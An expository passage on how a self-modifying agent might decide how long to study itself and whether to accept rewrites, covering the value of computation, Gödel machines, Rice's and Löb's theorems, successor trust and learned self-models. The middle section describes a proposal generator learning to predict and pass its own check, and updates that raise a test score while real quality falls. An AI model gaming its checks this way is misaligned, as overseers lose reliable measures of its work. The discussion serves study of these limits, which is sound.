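After a successful repair, the agent should measure again. If the transcriber doubles the speed of its image cleaning, that routine falls from 40% of its running time to 25%, and a routine that took 10% now takes 12.5%. Speeding up the smaller routine would therefore save a slightly larger share of the running time than before. If the agent also uses the improved routine when it studies itself, its next investigation may take fewer hours. Amdahl's law still limits the total speedup, because whatever the agent can't speed up, such as waiting for the scanner, takes up a growing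 share of its time as everything else gets faster.

### When to stop looking

An agent that spends its whole break-even share expects to gain nothing by it, so it should normally stop sooner. It can also decide as it goes along. Suppose the transcriber thinks it equally likely that its image-cleaning routine does or doesn't contain a fault it could repair, that the repair would make it a quarter faster overall, and that if there is a fault, each hour of reading has a 2% chance of uncovering it. The longer it reads without finding anything, the less likely it is that there is anything to find:

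| Hours already spent in vain | Chance that there is a fault | Chance of finding it in the next hour | Expected gain from the next hour, in hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% | 2.5 |
| 25 | 38% | 0.75% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 27% | 0.53% | 1.3 |
| 65 | 21% | 0.42% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 12% | 0.23% | 0.5 |

Each further hour of investigation takes an hour away from transcribing. The transcriber should therefore stop looking for a fault after about 65 hours, even though the chance that there is one is still about one in five. The hours already spent matter to this decision only as evidence about the routine.

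The value of computation is the gain from the next hour of thinking minus the cost of that hour. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes it as the value of information applied to something the agent would learn by thinking. The difference between learning by thinking and learning from new observations matters for an agent that reads its own code, because the code may already be in its memory, and then everything it could learn by reading follows from what it has. Ordinary decision theory assumes that agents know whatever follows from what they know. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991), an economist's study of limited rationality, begins with a puzzle that the statistician L. J. Savage raised in 1967. According to the theory, a person who bets on a remote digit of π ought to compute that digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize.

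Lipman solves this by treating the unknown consequence as uncertain to the agent. In one of his examples, a person can take either $100 or a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. If she thinks the two answers equally likely, either choice is worth $100 to her on average. If she could test the number before choosing, she would get $100 if it was prime and $200 if it wasn't, an average of $150, so the test is worth up to $50. The transcriber is in the same position when it can see a long routine but doesn't know whether the routine contains a fault.

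The idea of choosing computations by their expected effect on a decision goes back to the 1960s. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to work by James Matheson and by Good in 1968. Good later used the name "Type II rationality" for agents that solve the problem of how much to think before they act. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned the idea into a working program for the board game Othello. They treated each step of the program's search as a decision like any other and estimated its value by assuming that it would be the last step before the program moved. For a computation C with possible results r, this gives

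VOC(C) = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ EU(a | r) − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(C).

The agent performs whichever computation has the highest value, and stops when none has a value above zero. Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step assumption does not hold in general, but their program still soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions the same way.

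According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the one-step rule is optimal when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before, and leads to too little computation otherwise. The search for the fault in the image-cleaning routine meets this condition, as the falling gains in the table indicate, but other investigations don't. Suppose the transcriber could switch to a new page reader, which is useful only if it can handle both typing and handwriting. The transcriber thinks that each has an even chance of working, independently of the other. If both work, switching gains it 200 hours of work, and if either fails, switching loses it 300. Each test takes 5 hours. After one passed test, switching would still be as likely to lose 300 hours as to gain 200, so neither test on its own can change the transcriber's decision, and the one-step rule puts the value of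 each at minus 5 hours. Yet if the transcriber runs the handwriting test only when the typing test succeeds, it spends 7.5 hours on average and has a one in four chance of gaining 200. This plan is worth about 42 hours, but an agent following the one-step rule would never begin it.

Hay and colleagues measured this weakness in a simulated choice among 25 options. Each option succeeded at an unknown rate, and each computation simulated one trial of one option. They varied the penalty per computation and scored each rule by how far its final choice fell short of the best option, plus its total penalty. As the penalty per computation shrank, the one-step rule stopped improving, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. A "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further computations on the same option, did significantly better than all the others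 they compared. It can favor running twenty trials where one would be useless. It wouldn't always help an agent that has to understand two interacting parts of its program at once, because it assumes that each computation is informative about only one option.

They also proved that the one-step rule can stop too early but never recommends another computation when the optimal policy would stop. A cautious agent can therefore follow the rule when it recommends computing, but should look further ahead before stopping. If the rule would stop in every situation that the agent could still reach by computing, stopping is optimal.

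There is also an upper limit on how many computations the optimal policy performs on average, which is the value of perfect information divided by the time one computation takes, with both measured in hours of work. If complete knowledge of an edit's effects would be worth 100 hours and each test takes two hours, the optimal policy runs at most 50 tests on average. In an unlucky run, it may run many more. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time and another known to succeed half the time. Each simulated success of the uncertain option cancels one simulated failure. Whenever the two counts are equal, the agent is exactly as uncertain as when it began, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile now. An agent may therefore rationally spend more hours on a decision than the decision was worth. The transcriber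 is partly protected from this because every discovery is worth less as its remaining hours run down.

What an agent should examine also depends on its alternatives. In another of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Checking either one subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. If these are its only options, the agent should check option 1, because it would otherwise choose option 2, and only good news about option 1 would change that choice. If it also has a safe option worth 1, it should check option 2, because it could switch to the safe option if option 2 turned out to be worth 0.25. The transcriber therefore can't give each of its routines a fixed score for how much it deserves study. A reliable spare routine, for instance, makes it more useful to know whether the current one is faulty.

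*Selecting Computations* also includes a test in a real game, Go on a small board. The program used estimates of the value of information to choose its simulations, and it saved unused ones for later moves. At 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a standard method. The researchers set the threshold for stopping at a fixed number they had found by trial. Stopping early led to poorly chosen moves when few simulations were available, and the saved simulations helped little when there were very many. A transcriber may likewise gain most from a careful stopping rule when its budget is neither very tight nor very generous.

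### Planning the investigation

Before it reads any code, the transcriber can think about which files to read and in what order. This is metareasoning, reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop, and it also takes time. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) ask how an agent should divide limited time between planning its reasoning and carrying it out. When the aim is to finish as soon as possible, their answer is to keep planning until another second of planning would save less than a second of execution.

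Suppose the transcriber would need 40 hours to read the relevant code in alphabetical order. An hour of planning could give it a better order and cut the reading to 25 hours. A second hour would cut the reading to 20 hours, and a third to 19.5. Including planning, the totals are 40, 26, 22 and 22.5 hours, so it should plan for two hours. Planning also lowers c in the break-even rule, so an investigation that wasn't worth 40 hours may be worth 22.

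But the transcriber had to know how much time each hour of planning would save, and working that out also takes time. Horvitz and Breese account for this by having the agent divide its time between carrying out the solution, planning it, and deciding on the division. They set aside a small, constant amount of time for that decision, so the agent doesn't also have to decide how long to spend on it.

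### Deciding how to decide

Without such a device, the reasoning could go on forever. If finding the best action takes too much effort, an agent may look for the best procedure for choosing an action. If that also takes too much effort, it may look for the best procedure for choosing a procedure, and so on. The economist John Conlisk discussed this regress in a 1996 survey of work on bounded rationality, and Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates it with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In his notation, D₀ is the choice between amounts of money, D₁ adds ways of deliberating about the amount, and D₂ adds ways of choosing how to deliberate. For the transcriber, D₀ is the choice between possible edits, D₁ adds investigations that might help it choose an edit, and D₂ adds ways of planning those investigations.

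Lipman argues that the regress does no harm when properly understood. He describes two operations. The first takes a set of options and gives the agent's uncertainty about them. The second takes that uncertainty and gives everything the agent could do to reduce it. Applying both to D₀ gives D₁, applying them to D₁ gives D₂, and so on. Lipman looks for a fixed point, which is a set of options that the two operations leave unchanged. Such a set already contains every way the agent could think further about its options, including that very thinking. He proves that a fixed point always exists, though the series sometimes reaches one only after transfinite steps, which come after all the finite ones.

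An economist who wants a complete description of the agent's situation has to construct this series, but the agent doesn't have to go through it. Given that description, Lipman's agent chooses what looks best to it, however mistaken it is about its options. This removes the apparent contradiction in an agent of limited rationality using an optimal decision procedure, but it doesn't give the transcriber a procedure.

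Thorstad doubts such solutions even as descriptions. Higher levels rapidly take more effort to solve and soon bring little benefit, so each one added makes the problem less like the one any bounded agent faces. A complete description also doesn't guarantee that a rational choice exists. He cites Philippe Mongin's result, from another attempt to end the regress, in which a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action in every possible state of the world. A transcriber that deliberated like this would study itself for the same number of hours whether or not it had found signs of a fault, and it is normally irrational to be so insensitive to evidence.

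Thorstad also objects that many solutions to the regress judge an action solely by the deliberation that led to it. He would assess actions, deliberation and higher-level choices separately. Suppose the transcriber times its routines, finds nothing unusual, decides not to look further, and so misses a fault that reduces its speed by a fifth. Its decision to stop was reasonable, but it doesn't follow that it had most reason to leave the fault in place.

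For an agent with work to do, falling returns offer a more practical way to end this regress. Planning an investigation can save at most the time the investigation would take, unless it also improves the findings, and thinking about how to plan can save at most the time the planning would take. If an investigation takes 50 hours, planning it takes 2, and planning the planning would take several minutes, the levels above that are not worth considering. The transcriber can stop at a level where even a perfect decision would save less time than it takes to make.

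It can also use a rule that takes almost no thought to apply. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* reports that perfect metareasoning is intractable, but that some metareasoning can do better than either attempting it perfectly or doing none. In *Learning to select computations*, an agent learns from experience which computations are worth performing, so it doesn't have to work out their value each time. An agent that has debugged many programs might learn to spend an hour timing the program, to read only the routines that take more than a tenth of the total, and to give up on each after a day without progress. The agent doesn't have to justify this rule by another rule each time it uses it.

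Bounded optimality handles the regress in a similar way. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent's whole program rather than each decision it makes, so the program's habits of deliberation count only through their results. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Stuart Russell explains that this standard always has a solution because a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, and one of them, or a few that tie, must do better than the rest. Usually the machine's designers search for that program in their own time, but an agent that rewrites itself has to search during time it also needs for its work. It can't work out how long to search from the fact that a best program exists, and even a million bits of program memory allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

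Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only when it can prove that doing so is better than searching further. Most agents will have to rely on learned rules and rough estimates. Learned rules are a particular problem for self-investigation because each repair changes the program the agent was running when it learned them. An agent that learned to investigate often, because most investigations found a fault, may keep looking for faults that are no longer there after it has removed the obvious ones.

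## Proving that a change to oneself is an improvement

An agent wouldn't have to rely on old habits if it could prove that a change would improve it, because the proof would be about the program it is running now. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that changes itself only when it has such a proof. Its software has two parts, which run side by side. The solver does the machine's ordinary work and can be any program. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of the software and for proofs that they are worth making. A rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

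To prove anything about itself, the machine needs axioms, which are statements that it can use in a proof without proving them. Its designer supplies axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory;
- how much each instruction and each output costs, and which inputs count as rewards;
- what the designer knows or assumes about the environment, which may be only probabilities;
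- the rules of arithmetic, probability and the handling of text;
- the machine's initial state, including the text of its own program;
- the utility function that the machine has to maximise.

For the transcriber, utility could be the expected number of pages it finishes in the time it has left.

The machine builds its proofs with six instructions, none of which can add an incorrect step. One of them copies the current contents of part of memory into the proof as a fact, which lets the machine use what it has learned since it started. This doesn't work for every part of memory. For example, the machine can't read which instruction it is carrying out, because reading takes many instructions and the answer changes with each one. It can sometimes work out such a value from its code instead.

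### The target theorem

Before the machine rewrites itself at a time t₁, it has to prove a target theorem of the form

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

Here s(t₁) is the state of the machine at t₁, Env(t₁) is the state of its environment, and u is the expected utility from t₁ until the end of the machine's lifetime. The switchbit is a bit of memory, initially 0. If the machine sets it to 1, the rewrite replaces the present program. t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time.

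The right-hand side is what the machine would achieve by keeping its present program for now. That program includes the proof searcher, which would go on looking for other rewrites and make any that it proved to be better. The right-hand side therefore includes both the benefit of anything the searcher might still find and the time it would take to find it. So a proof of the target theorem also proves that the machine should make this change now rather than search longer first. An agent guided by the value of computation only estimates whether more thinking is worthwhile.

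Suppose the transcriber is a Gödel machine with 100 hours left. It gives half its time to the proof searcher, so it finishes 500 pages an hour instead of 1,000. If it deleted the searcher, it would finish 100,000 pages in the time left. The proof that this is an improvement is short if the axioms include the fact that the scanner delivers at most 1,000 pages an hour. Nothing the searcher could find would take the machine above that rate, and until it found something the machine would stay at 500. The machine then deletes the searcher and never investigates itself again.

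Without the axiom about the scanner, the machine would have to prove that the searcher won't find anything good enough to make up for the pages the machine loses by searching. If this is true but the machine can't prove it, the machine will go on giving half its time to the search until the 100 hours are over. So the target theorem settles how long to investigate only when the machine can prove the answer. Otherwise the machine keeps the division of time its designer chose at the start.

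Schmidhuber mentions changing this division as one of the simplest rewrites the machine might make. He doesn't expect it to give up proof search altogether in most cases, but it might in what he calls uninteresting environments, where the best it can do is repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible.

He also points out that limited rewrites are often easier to justify than total ones. In his example, it is 8 p.m., an agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now and settle the details later. Similarly, the machine may easily prove that it should double the speed of a subroutine in its searcher. It only has to show which side of the inequality is greater, without calculating either. Such a rewrite also keeps the searcher, so the machine may still find something better later.

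### What "globally optimal" leaves out

Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that the machine makes in this way globally optimal, meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The comparison includes the later rewrites that each choice would lead to. He therefore argues that one proof covers improving the machine, improving how it improves itself, and so on, which would remove the regress of deciding how to decide.

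The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and measures utility by them, so a false axiom about the archive could let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite is good. It also compares the rewrite only with alternatives that the machine's own searcher would later find. A mediocre rewrite can therefore be globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense even if a far better transcription program exists, as long as the searcher would never have reached it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. A transcriber could spend half its life searching, prove nothing, and transcribe only half the pages it otherwise could have.

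There may be no proof that a change is an improvement, even when it is. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it can't prove.

A proof may also exist but take too long to find. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, giving each a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. If one of these programs would write the needed proof, the searcher will find it in at most a constant multiple of the steps that program takes. The constant doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but each bit of the program's length halves its share of the time, so for a 100-bit program the constant is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the search could then take 40 trillion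 years for every step the program needs. Schmidhuber lets the machine rewrite its searcher to speed this up, but it must find the proof for that rewrite with the slow searcher. He leaves open which useful theorems a designer should add to the axioms to give the search a better start.

How hard the proof is also depends on what the change affects. To justify removing the dictionary fault, the transcriber has to show that the dictionary doesn't change between pages, so that keeping a copy in memory gives the same results as reloading it and saves the loading time. The axioms about its hardware and program may be enough for this. To justify a change that helps it read handwritten dates, it would need axioms about the handwriting in the archive and a proof about how billions of weights respond to that handwriting.

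Schmidhuber replies to such worries that where no proof exists, people can't do much either. But programmers routinely improve software by trying changes and measuring the results, without proving anything. Some of Schmidhuber's own earlier programs also worked this way, rewriting themselves and from time to time undoing any rewrites that hadn't led to a lasting rise in reward. He reports that they solved a complex task, although he regards the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory.

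*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to build a Gödel machine. Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, had written Sleight, a programming system in which running programs can inspect and change their own code and variables. On a desktop computer, it gave a program about 50 million opportunities a second to start inspecting itself, and he considered that part of the problem solved. He was still encoding the rules by which the system runs, so that a program inside it could reason about them. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are usually designed to reason about things that don't change during the proof, while a Gödel machine's prover is part of the running program it reasons about.

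Nobody seems to have reported a finished Gödel machine since. Practical systems in this tradition test their rewrites instead of proving them useful, as *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) notes.

### Having the code and knowing what it does

The Gödel machine starts with the text of its own program. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, implies that any program can obtain its own text without having to store a complete copy of itself, which would have to include another copy, and so on. One way to do this is to build the program from two parts, A and B. Part A writes out the text of B. Part B reads this output, works out the text of the program that would write it, which is A, and joins the two texts. The program then has its full text and can use it in any further calculation.

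But having the text isn't always enough to predict what the program will do. Suppose a program H could read any program and correctly determine whether it would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that gives its own text to H and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts it will stop and stopping if H predicts it will run forever. H is wrong about this program, so no such H can exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this question, the halting problem, has no general solution.

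Rice's theorem extends the result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide for every program whether it has such a property. For example, no program can determine for every transcription program whether any page would make it output only "illegible". The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction. Nor does it apply to what a program does with a given page in its first million steps, which anyone can find out by running it for that long.

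Schmidhuber considers the objection that Rice's theorem might limit a Gödel machine to proving trivial improvements. He answers that the theorem concerns infinite ranges of inputs, while the machine will meet a limited number of events in its lifetime. The transcriber also needs to understand only its own program, and it can choose to consider only edits whose effects it can work out.

### Checking for real improvements

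Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply these results to an agent that must accept or reject proposed replacements for itself. Call the present program p and the proposed one q. A check V reads both and always halts with a decision. The score J(p) is 1 if p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it is 0. A real improvement is a q with J(q) > J(p). Moser and colleagues ask for a check that is sound, meaning that it accepts only real improvements, and complete, meaning that it accepts all of them. They prove that there is no such check:

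1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that obtains its own text and runs V on p and q. It outputs 0 if V accepts q, and 1 if V rejects q.
3. If V accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p, so V isn't sound.
4. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, which is better than p, so V isn't complete.

Since V always halts, it must do one or the other.

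Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are classical and that this first result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also show that several workarounds fail. One is to ask only for a procedure that picks one real improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. This fails even if the procedure can read the program that generates the list, because that program can include a proposal whose output depends on what the procedure picks. Letting the check toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time doesn't help either, because an ordinary program could run through all the possible tosses and choose the likelier verdict. Keeping the check secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

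An agent that is honestly looking for improvements has no reason to write q. A transcriber that wants to clean images faster won't propose a program that runs its own check and then does the opposite. Moser and colleagues think real proposals can come close to q when whatever generates them learns to predict the check and is rewarded for passing it. That could happen to an agent that both proposes and checks its own edits, since it sees the result of every check.

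Either guarantee is easy to have without the other, since a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The Gödel machine's check is sound but more useful than rejecting everything, because it accepts every rewrite that comes with a valid proof. Moser and colleagues show that any check of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could list all the provable improvements by going through every possible proof in turn, but no program can list all the real ones, because p may score 0 by running forever, and running it would never reveal that. If the provable improvements left out only finitely many real ones, adding those by hand would give a complete list, which is impossible.

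Both guarantees hold again if the agent limits its tests. Suppose it considers a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time for generating each one, and counts a program as successful only if it outputs 1 within T steps. It can then run every test and take the first proposal that scores higher than its present program. This procedure always finishes and never accepts a proposal that doesn't score higher. If all the proposals are generated in time, it also finds a higher-scoring one whenever there is one. The program q no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run this whole procedure inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

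The agent also knows before it starts how long such an investigation can last, so it can compare that limit with its break-even time. If the transcriber considers 50 proposals, with up to six minutes to write each and 54 minutes to test it, it needs at most 50 hours, plus 54 minutes to test its present program.

But these guarantees concern the test score, and the test score can rise while real quality falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens at every step. With ten tasks and a time limit for each, it looks like this:

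| Version | Tasks solved in time (test score) | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks failed | All tasks solved (true score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another that it used to solve slowly. No proposal is designed to deceive the test. The slow successes exceeded the test's time limit and already counted as failures, so losing them doesn't lower the score. Comparing each version with the original wouldn't expose the problem either, because the original scores 0 on the test. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit. They leave open how fast quality could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

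Whether the transcriber should mind such a loss depends on its goal. If it could transcribe thousands of other pages in the day it takes to read one faded page, it may be right to lose the ability to read that page. The true score would then also have to account for time.

### Knowing one's code and knowing that one is right

Even an agent with unlimited time can't know everything about itself. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, considers an idealised machine that knows arithmetic, knows whatever follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows these things. Everything it knows is true. Such a machine might know its own code, meaning exactly which program generates the list of things it knows, or its own factivity, meaning that whatever it knows is true. The logician William Reinhardt had shown that it can't know both.

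Gödel's work suggests why. If the machine knows that everything it knows is true, it can conclude that it will never list the false statement 0 = 1. If it also knows which program it is, it can express this conclusion as an arithmetic statement about that program, which amounts to the claim that its own system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

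The machine can have either piece of knowledge without the other. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that it can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which. Alexander, who first presented the contrast in his 2013 dissertation, constructs a truthful machine that knows which program it is but doesn't know that it is truthful. He gives the machine an axiom stating that the things it knows are exactly those that program number n lists, and uses Kleene's theorem to find an n that makes the axiom true.

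This conflict hardly affects the transcriber. Some of its beliefs are probably false, so it couldn't know that it is always right even if such knowledge were logically possible. To repair the dictionary fault, it only has to be right about the dictionary. The conflict matters more for an agent that wants to prove it is reliable before it acts.

Alexander also describes groups of machines that avoid part of the problem. In one group, each machine knows the exact code of every machine and knows that the machines below it in a certain order are truthful, but does not know that it is truthful itself. A similar pattern appears when an agent has to decide whether to trust the program that will replace it.

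### Trusting a successor

When an agent rewrites itself, researchers often treat the new program as its successor. The tiling problem is to find agents that can trust their successors, and all later ones, to keep serving the same goals. *Embedded Agency* (2019) counts it among the problems of delegating work to another agent that may be more capable. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, want an agent to reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is. Such an agent can't predict each decision its successor will make, so it has to trust its successor's decisions in general.

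For agents that rely on proof, a theorem of the logician Martin Löb stands in the way. It applies to any proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, and *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a formal statement. If the system can prove "if X is provable, then X", it can already prove X. The proof is short:

1. Just as a program can obtain its own text, a sentence can refer to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then X".
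2. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two statements it can prove X. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then X is provable".
3. Suppose that it also proves "if X is provable, then X". Together with step 2, this gives "if L is provable, then X".
4. That sentence is L. So the system has proved L, and can prove that L is provable.
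5. From L and the provability of L, it proves X.

A consistent system therefore can't prove "if X is provable, then X" for any X that it can't prove, such as 0 = 1, so it can't show in general that everything it proves is true.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that Löb's theorem creates a difficulty for an agent that modifies itself, known as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the transcriber acts only when it has proved that the action won't damage the archive, and wants to hand over to a faster successor with the same rule and the same axioms. The transcriber can prove that the successor will take an action only after proving it harmless. To conclude that the action is harmless, the transcriber also needs to prove that if the successor can prove the action harmless, then it is harmless. By Löb's theorem, the transcriber can prove this only for actions it can already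 prove harmless itself. It would have to examine the successor's possible actions one by one in advance, and would lose much of the benefit of a faster successor.

The Gödel machine may face this problem too, and Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. To replace its proof searcher, the machine must show that the new searcher's later rewrites will be good, which seems to require that the new searcher prove only true statements. A rewrite that leaves the searcher alone may avoid some of this difficulty, because the machine will have the same searcher whether or not it makes the rewrite. So the single proof that Schmidhuber expects to cover all later changes may be hardest to find when the machine is replacing its searcher.

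One way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its predecessor's. *a simple model of the loebstacle* mentions chains of systems in which each can prove that the next is consistent. But an agent that rewrites itself many times would then lose some deductive power with each rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents without this decline. According to Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each agent in these sequences can justify activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start.

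Weaver suggests another approach, in which the second agent only thinks and lets the first act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean forbidding it to change certain parts of its code. The transcriber, for instance, could rewrite the routines that propose edits, but not the routine that decides whether to apply them. It could still become much better at finding improvements, but its standard for accepting them would stay fixed.

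The proof of Löb's theorem also depends on assumptions about reasoning that a logician could change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about itself. These logics assume that the agent draws the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows it, and knows whatever it can prove, and together these assumptions lead to Löb's theorem. The paper presents two logics that avoid this problem and still give a defensible account of a rational agent's knowledge and belief.

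Agents that deal in probabilities may avoid the obstacle, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013, but he didn't show that they would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results showing such trust for agents that maximise expected utility. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), doubts that proof gives an agent much extra security. He considers an agent's proofs about the world no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on the arbitrary probabilities it assumed at the start. His objection is weaker against proofs about a program's text, which need far fewer assumptions about the world.

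### What a practical agent can still find out

Every real computer has a finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle. A program that receives no further input must either stop or eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. But even a small memory has so many possible states that the repetition could take far longer than the agent's lifetime to occur. Time is usually the limit for a real agent, and it would still be a limit even if every question about the agent's program had a computable answer.

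The theorems of Rice and of Moser and colleagues rule out only checks that are right about every program, so a check could still be right about most of the edits an agent actually considers. Moser and colleagues stress that self-improvement remains possible. Suppose the transcriber wants to know whether an edit would spoil many of its pages. It tries the edit on 300 pages picked at random from the archive and compares the results with correct transcriptions. If the edit spoils at least one page in a hundred, the sample will include a spoiled page about 95% of the time. The test takes only 18 minutes of transcribing.

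Errors accumulate when an agent tests many edits. If 50 harmful edits each have a 5% chance of passing, the agent will accept two or three of them on average. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical evidence and limits the risk of accepting a harmful edit over the whole series of changes. The agent still faces some combination of more errors, more missed improvements and more testing.

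Tests are unlikely to catch rare disasters. A sample of 300 pages has only a 0.3% chance of including a problem that affects one page in 100,000. If that problem makes the program delete the archive, the transcriber would need a proof that it can't happen. By Rice's theorem, no method can settle such a question for every program, but the transcriber can restrict itself to edits that make the question easy. If the edited program has no instructions that delete or overwrite files, and can't create new instructions or call other programs, the transcriber can prove that the archive is safe by reading the program's text once. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that systems which modify themselves should attach proofs to their modifications, and thinks that progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. The transcriber could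 ask for a proof that an edit leaves the archive intact, and test whether the edit speeds up transcription.

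## Learned self-models and introspective reports

An agent that can't prove much about its code, and doesn't have the resources to trace it, can still learn from records of its past behavior. If the transcriber has logged its speed on thousands of pages, it can predict how fast it will work tomorrow without knowing why it works at that speed. This gives it an approximate self-model, which it learned the same way it might learn how often the scanner jams.

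In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard argues that an agent with limited resources needs a learned self-model to evaluate an upgrade. The agent chooses between actions by estimating their results with the computer it has. Suppose one action is to add a faster processor. The main benefit is that the agent would then estimate better and so choose better. To calculate that benefit directly, it would have to work out now what it would choose with the faster processor. It could simulate that processor, but too slowly to keep up with the environment. The agent has the same difficulty calculating how much it would lose if its hardware were damaged.

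The problem comes entirely from limited resources. Hibbard proves that an agent with enough computing power to evaluate every future exactly would never choose to modify itself, if it changes only for a strict improvement and the environment affects it only through its observations. Its present program already finds the best action in every situation, so no other program could do better.

His solution for limited agents is to look backwards. Once the transcriber has reached step t, it can calculate how well things went from any earlier step i. In simplified form, this past value is

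(uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱuₜ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹),

where uⱼ is the utility at step j and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. The division makes short stretches of history comparable with long ones. The agent adds these values to its history as if it had observed them, and learns to predict them from its actions and circumstances. If the transcriber finished a quarter more pages an hour in the weeks when it had twice the memory, its self-model will predict a gain from more memory. It never has to work out what it would do with that memory.

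A complete self-model would have to include a model of itself, and so on without end, but Hibbard argues that an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only approximate models of its environment and itself. An approximate model is enough for a question like the one about memory, which the agent can answer with a few numbers, without describing how it found them. But the agent's history has to include something like the proposed upgrade. A transcriber that has always had the same amount of memory has no data on the effect of adding more. And if its operators added memory only in weeks when it had typed forms to transcribe, its self-model will include gains from the typed forms in its estimate of the memory's effect.

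### Predicting one's own actions instead of planning them

An agent can also use a self-model to reduce how much planning it has to do. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an idealised agent, Self-AIXI, that does this. Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and plans for the highest expected reward. To judge one action, AIXI has to work out the best action at every later step, after every possible observation. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking five steps ahead involves ten billion sequences. After its next observation, AIXI discards this work and plans again from the beginning.

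Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's weighted mixture of possible environments, ξ, and adds a weighted mixture of possible policies, ζ. A policy gives a probability for each action after any history, and Self-AIXI treats each policy in the mixture as a hypothesis about itself. After each action, it gives more weight to the policies that made that action likely. Suppose the transcriber starts with two equally probable hypotheses, that it chooses letters over forms 90% of the time or that it does so 50% of the time. If it then chooses letters, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to about 64%.

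After a history h, Self-AIXI takes the action

π_S(h) = argmaxₐ Q(h, a),

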